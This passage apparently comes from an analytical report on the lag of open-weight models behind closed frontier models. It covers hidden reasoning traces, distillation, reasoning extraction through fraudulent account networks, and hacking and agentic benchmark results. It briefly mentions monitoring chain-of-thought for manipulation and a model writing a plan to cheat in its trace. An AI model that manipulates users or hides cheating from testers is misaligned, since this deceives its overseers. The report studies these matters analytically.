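OpenAI hid o1's traces from the start and showed users a summary written by a model. In its announcement, it said it weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. OpenAI hoped to monitor the traces for signs of bad behaviour, such as attempts to manipulate a user. That works only if the model can write freely, so OpenAI didn't want to train the traces to be polite or to follow its content rules. It also didn't want to show users the unpolished text.

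DeepSeek's safety tests give this last concern some support. Without DeepSeek's separate filter, R1 averaged 85.9% on six safety benchmarks when graders could see its trace and 89.7% when they couldn't. On HarmBench, which includes requests for dangerous or copyrighted material, the score rose from 35% to 58% with the trace hidden.

Google at first let users see Gemini's traces, which allowed Muennighoff's team to build s1. Google soon stopped showing them, probably because it feared distillation, according to Interconnects. Anthropic showed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, then switched to summarizing long traces when it released Claude 4 that May.

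Hiding a trace doesn't fully protect it. Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot AI both tried to get Claude to produce text that could stand in for its hidden reasoning, and the US agencies list extracting reasoning among the companies' methods. Lambert thinks followers obtain usable reasoning this way, because the data would otherwise be very hard to train on. Text that a model writes on request may differ from its hidden trace, but s1's results suggest that a student model can learn from imperfect traces.

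Companies also rely on their terms of use. Reuters reports that OpenAI restricts the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic forbids such use of its own outputs without permission. Such terms have existed for years, and academics and small developers in the US used to worry about them, but Lambert knows of no action against any of these academics or developers.

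Bans are also difficult to enforce. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies it accused bought access through resellers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic closed. Anthropic now looks for patterns across accounts, such as huge numbers of similar requests aimed at one skill, and shares what it finds with other companies and the authorities. Lambert expects stopping distillation to be much harder than stopping chip shipments.

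A newer approach is to make the outputs less useful for training. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that would do this without affecting ordinary customers. The US agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. The user wouldn't know the responses had been altered, as Hsiao (2026) points out in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*.

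This could work, because researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly makes the student worse, according to Interconnects. Changing only the final answers might achieve little, since almost half of s1's training examples had wrong answers. But those examples were real attempts at hard problems, and traces that a company had deliberately spoiled might do more damage. The agencies say that Chinese developers already check the quality of the data they collect to detect such measures.

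The surest defence is to withhold the model. Ho notes that leading companies could keep their most powerful systems for themselves or selected customers. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview for about two months. But Lambert doubts that any leading company will give up its API, because selling access to developers is too important to its business.

### Whether the lag grew after traces disappeared

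On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best open-weight model's lag rose from 3.6 months on 1 January 2025 to 8.5 months a year later. The second figure is higher than Epoch AI's averages for early 2026, partly because it is for a single day and doesn't account for statistical uncertainty. Google and Anthropic stopped showing full reasoning traces in the first half of 2025, so the timing is consistent with the idea that hiding them slowed followers down.

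The later lag is weak evidence of whether hiding reasoning traces slows rivals, because the leader's traces were never visible. OpenAI led the index for nearly all of 2025 and had hidden its models' reasoning since o1-preview, so there is no earlier period of open traces to compare with. DeepSeek still matched o1-preview in about four months.

Followers also gained a new supply of reasoning traces just as the old one was disappearing. Anyone can run R1 and read its full traces, and other open reasoning models soon came out. If the best teacher is often not the strongest model, traces from these open models may have replaced much of what Google and Anthropic withdrew.

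The lag then fell below five months when Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, although the leading companies were still hiding their traces. Moonshot AI may have made up for the missing traces with its own reinforcement learning or with reasoning it managed to extract, but benchmark scores don't show which it did.

The recent crackdown on accounts may provide a clearer test. Unnamed sources partly blamed better defences against distillation for the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5. If other Chinese releases are also delayed, it will be hard to tell how much those defences contributed, because the new American rule on renting chips took effect in the same month.

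### What hidden reasoning costs users and outsiders

Willison objected to OpenAI's decision to hide o1-preview's reasoning on the day the model was released. As a developer, he wanted to see how a model had handled a complicated request, and he called hiding the key details a step backwards. Customers also pay for the hidden tokens. If an answer is wrong, they can't look for the step where the reasoning failed, and a summary may leave that step out.

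Secretly altering answers would also harm customers wrongly classed as distillers, who would be paying for worse answers without being told. A university study that ran thousands of similar queries could closely resemble the pattern Anthropic describes, and its results would be unreliable for reasons the researchers had no way to discover.

When a company hides its models' reasoning traces, outside researchers lose a way to check those models. OpenAI wanted traces to reflect the model's actual reasoning so that it could monitor them, but by hiding them it became the only party that can routinely do so. An independent tester who sees only the final answer may miss a plan to cheat that the model wrote in its trace. Researchers who want to study complete traces without a company's permission have to use open-weight models, which are usually several months behind the systems that most need checking.

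## Whether the gap is larger on long agentic tasks

Open-weight models are probably two or three months further behind on long agentic tasks than on short tasks of the same kind. The best evidence comes from hacking tests, because government institutes have compared open and closed models on both short and long hacking tasks. Even so, the lag on long tasks is close to the lag on general tests, and it doesn't seem to have grown during 2026.

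### Why agentic skill might spread slowly

To teach a model agentic work, a developer needs realistic software for it to practise in and has to let it attempt each task many times, which is expensive when the attempts are long. UK AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens on one simulated attack, and estimated that a run of that length costs $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. R1-Zero learned to reason from about 5.3 million attempts. At $46 each, that many attempts would cost over $240 million, while DeepSeek put the cost of training R1-Zero and R1 at $294,000. The actual difference would be smaller, because developers pay less than list price and can train on shorter tasks.

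Followers may also learn less from their users. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies' models, were open-weight in August 2026. But customers can run an open model on their own machines or through another company, so its developer may never see where long tasks go wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI run their own coding tools and can learn from how people use them.

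Distillation is also harder on long agentic tasks. A student model can learn to write a function from short answers, but not to recover when that function breaks something twenty steps later. A follower can collect whole agentic sessions, but each one uses many more tokens than a short answer. In hacking, closed developers also block many of the most useful outputs. The Decoder suggested this as a reason for Kimi K3's weak results, because a training set built from Claude's answers would contain few examples of advanced attacks. If so, hacking tests may overstate the lag on ordinary agentic work.

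Long tasks also magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose the leader gets 99% of steps right, the follower gets 98% right, and any mistake ruins the task:

| Length of task | Leader's success rate | Follower's success rate | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 90% | 82% | 9 points |
| 100 steps | 37% | 13% | 23 points |

The score gap is much larger on the long task than on the short one, but the lag in months is the same, because the follower matches the leader at every task length once it also gets 99% of steps right. A large score gap on long tasks is therefore weak evidence of a long lag.

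Some agentic skill may also be easy to add with targeted training. *How to game the METR plot* argues that Moonshot AI or DeepSeek could do better on METR's tests by collecting machine-learning and security tasks, or paying vendors for them, and fine-tuning on them. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released 59 days after GLM-5.2, gives this view some support. VentureBeat's *GLM-5.3 is here with advanced cyber capabilities* reports that the company kept GLM-5.2's base model and improved it with much more post-training. Axios adds that Z.ai let the model practise security tasks in controlled environments.

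### The open models METR has timed

METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is the time skilled professionals need to do the same work. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and security. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists when METR added each result. DeepSeek-R1 appeared in March 2025, DeepSeek-V3 and several Qwen models in June, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in August and Kimi K2 Thinking in November. Over the next six months, METR added eight more closed models and no open ones.

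METR says it has limited capacity and prioritizes tests that help it assess the risks of autonomous AI. Open models also take extra work to test, because METR has to find a suitable company to host them.

METR published the data behind its June 2025 tests, so the backward-looking lag can be calculated for DeepSeek's models. The table adds METR's later results for two other open models on the same tasks.

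| Open-weight model | Time horizon | First closed model with at least as long a horizon | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | 18 minutes | o1-preview (22 minutes) | 3.5 months |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 27 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version (29 minutes) | 3.0 months |
| R1-0528, May 2025 | 31 minutes | o1 (39 minutes) | 5.7 months |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | 45 minutes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (54 minutes) | 5.3 months |
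| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 58 minutes | o3 (92 minutes) | 6.7 months |

The lag on METR's agentic tasks roughly doubled during 2025, but the lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index grew by a similar amount. On both measures, DeepSeek V3 comes just below o1-preview, and R1-0528 just below o1. METR's results therefore give no sign that open models were further behind on its agentic tasks than in general.

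The estimates are very rough. R1's estimate of 27 minutes has an interval of 14 to 51 minutes, which includes the horizons of both Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 and o1 from December 2024. METR also spent only about one working day adapting its setup to each DeepSeek and Qwen model, less than it spent on some earlier models, so it may have underestimated them.

An hour is also no longer a long task. Mozilla puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. METR's newer task set includes 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR has timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). METR warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the skills relevant to AI research were also getting harder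 to measure.

### Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months

Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data in September 2026 and estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. It found that open models' time horizons were doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If those rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

There is too little data to support that forecast. Mozilla cites METR's newer tasks, but louismegatron says METR's results for those tasks include no Chinese model. METR has tested eight open models on the older tasks since 2024, the latest from November 2025. Unless Mozilla had other data, its trend for open models depends on those eight.

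The fast doubling also depends on where the trend starts. The oldest of the eight models, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, has a horizon of about two minutes.

| Models compared | Change in time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Open: Qwen2-72B to Kimi K2 Thinking | 2 to 58 minutes in 17 months | 3.6 months |
| Open: DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 27 to 58 minutes in 9.5 months | 8.6 months |
| Closed: o1 to GPT-5 | 39 to 138 minutes in 8 months | 4.4 months |

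Measuring from Qwen2-72B gives nearly the same figure as Mozilla's. Measuring from R1 reverses the result, with closed models improving about twice as fast as open-weight ones. The estimate of early growth is probably too steep, because METR's list omits Llama 3.1 405B, a stronger model than Qwen2-72B.

Mozilla also says that closed models can handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours and that open models can do so four months later. None of the eight open models reached a horizon of one hour, so the claim about open models is an extrapolation.

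louismegatron used the older data to argue that Chinese models can match leading American ones by attempting each task twice, at a lower total cost. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 40% of the time would succeed at least once in two tries 64% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 0.64

METR's results suggest that repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks and failed every attempt at another third. Retrying can't help with tasks a model always fails, and when it does help, the user still has to recognise which attempt worked.

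### Agentic and short-answer tests of the same models

CAISI has tested several Chinese models on both agentic tasks and questions with short answers. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models trailed by the most in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. Two months later, CAISI found a similar pattern with Kimi K2 Thinking:

| Test | Kimi K2 Thinking | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
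|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 84% | 67% | 92% |
| GPQA (science) | 84% | 79% | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 56% | 67% | 63% |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 51% | 67% | 66% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 40% | 47% | 74% |

Kimi K2 Thinking beat Claude Opus 4, which was five and a half months older, in mathematics and science, but lost to it on all three agentic tests. Anthropic's priorities explain part of this, since Opus 4 was unusually weak in mathematics for a leading model and unusually strong in software repair. But Kimi K2 Thinking was also further behind GPT-5 on two of the three agentic tests than on the mathematics or science test.

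CAISI didn't convert these gaps into months. Its estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro lags by eight months combines five fields with equal weight, so it doesn't separate agentic work from the rest. Its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 does give a separate result for hacking. CAISI put the model about six months behind overall but judged it similar at hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, which was only a little over four months older. If agentic skill spread slowly, one would expect the hacking gap to be larger than the overall gap.

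GLM-5.2 appeared to do much worse in software engineering. On PortBench, CAISI's private program-porting test, it scored 42%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6 and 41% for OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. PortBench is both agentic and private, so it can't show which of these caused the difference.

Results also vary between agentic tests. Mozilla lists Kimi K3 at 88.3 on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.1, half a point below GPT-5.6 Sol. On FrontierSWE, a software engineering test, Kimi K3 scored 81.2 and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.6. Kimi K3 led on tests of spreadsheets and web research. Most of these scores come from the companies selling the models.

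### Short and long hacking tests

UK AISI's July 2026 study is the best direct comparison of short and long tasks, because the same testers gave both to the same models. Models had five attempts at each of the 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 lagged by about four months at all four difficulty levels. DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by about five months.

For the long test, UK AISI built a simulated company network with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model got ten attempts. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was 6.7 months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the leading models at hacking even when it came out.

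So the lag was at least two months longer on the long test for both models. For GLM-5.2, however, the whole difference is the 73 days between two successive Anthropic releases, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. UK AISI treats its long tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled, which fits either explanation.

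UK AISI and CAISI found in July that Kimi K3 got further, reaching step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes did not give Kimi K3's lag in months.

Kimi K3.1 Pro did better still on three new networks with stronger defences. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares it to a closed model from June 2026, which implies a lag of about four to five months. UK AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot AI had removed hacking data before releasing the weights, so the model might otherwise have come closer.

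The December result also resolves whether open models would repeat the jump made by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a question UK AISI had left open in July. Anthropic announced the preview on 7 April 2026 (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). If Mythos 5 is at least as capable as the preview, an open model matched the jump on long tests within 211 days, or about seven months.

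GLM-5.3 may have caught up faster on a shorter test. Z.ai announced it 129 days after Mythos Preview and published the weights about two weeks later. Axios reported that it scored 84.5% on the flaw-finding test CyberGym, ahead of Claude Fable 5. If that counts as catching up with Mythos, the lag was a little over four months. But the score comes from Z.ai's own testing and covers only one skill.

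A broader index gives a longer lag for the same model. Epoch AI combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a special version of the ECI, which it used in October to estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on this index. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a flaw, and open models seem to have caught up sooner at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

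Using 291 tasks, Lyptus Research estimated that open models were 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder, which falls between the estimates above. It also estimated that the length of hacking task the best models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The lag equals one doubling, so open models could handle tasks about half as long.

### A long lag without agentic work

Epoch AI's furniture test is a useful check because it involves neither hacking nor long projects. It began when staff bought a piece of IKEA furniture, laid out and labelled the parts, and gave AI models the instruction manual. According to Epoch AI, the models had to identify the step in which each part was first used. The later benchmark uses 60 photographs from three furniture builds.

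On the furniture test, which measures visual and spatial reasoning, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Open models trailed by about seven months, or about 36 percentage points if progress was even. That lag is as long as GLM-5.2's on the simulated network, so task length can't be the only reason for a long lag. Open developers may put less effort into skills that popular benchmarks don't cover.

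### Larger than on other tests, or growing

Whether the lag is larger on agentic tasks than in general depends on which agentic tests are used. The table compares the two lags for the same open models, so both columns refer to the same months.

| Open-weight model | General tests | Hacking tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months (CAISI) | 5 months on short tasks, over 7 on long ones (UK AISI) |
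| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months (CAISI), 6.9 months (ECI) | 4 months on short tasks, 6.7 on long ones (UK AISI) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 4.9 months to match Claude Fable 5 (Raschka) | 4 to 5 months on long tasks (UK AISI) |

Open models trailed the leaders by less on short hacking tasks than on general tests, but by about the same amount on long hacking tasks. General indexes now include many agentic tasks, which makes any difference between the general and agentic gaps harder to see.

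Epoch AI's figures suggest a longer lag in hacking. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch's hacking index, while the lag on the general ECI had fallen below five months in late July, shortly before GLM-5.3 came out. That difference of about two months is no larger than the disagreements between evaluators. Cloutier and colleagues found a lag of 4.8 months on their agentic tests, which is also within the usual range for general indexes.

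There is less evidence that the agentic lag is growing. METR's results show it rising during 2025 but end that November. UK AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, 4 to 7 months by mid-2026, and a similar lag in December. Those figures cover only hacking, and the institute changed its long tests between July and December. Still, the lag should have risen over that period if agentic training had become too expensive for followers.

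The score gap widened for a while in 2026. After Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made large gains in the spring, GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps on the simulated network, while the best closed models averaged 28.5. Even so, open developers were fewer months behind than in 2025.

### What the tests miss about products

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals that a program can check. Real projects usually depend on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and other people. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when the whole result is judged for quality instead of only by automatic checks. METR's tests therefore can't show whether Ihle's team is right to suspect that open models are further behind in real work.

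CAISI also used the same basic agent software for every model in its agentic tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro. That makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out Anthropic's own coding tool, which many customers use with Claude and which manages the model's files, commands and memory. A good tool can make a model more useful without changing its weights.

The amount of computing a product allows can matter more than the lag. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon for hacking rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when researchers gave it ten million tokens instead of two million. At the study's doubling rate, that gain equals ten months of progress. Open models can benefit when their tokens are cheaper. UK AISI calculated that a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a customer could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Claude run.

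Token prices don't reflect all the expenses and difficulties of using open models. In Mozilla's 2026 developer survey, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to tooling rather than capability. Only 17% of respondents said the models weren't good enough, while 27% mentioned infrastructure costs and 24% maintenance. Closed models also come with security certification and privacy terms that many companies require. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, so it has a reason to blame tooling rather than the models.

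System-level safeguards can make a closed model less helpful for security work than its score suggests. CAISI and UK AISI switched off these safeguards before testing closed models' hacking skills, but ordinary customers can't do that. A security team whose legitimate work triggers the safeguards may find an older open model more useful.
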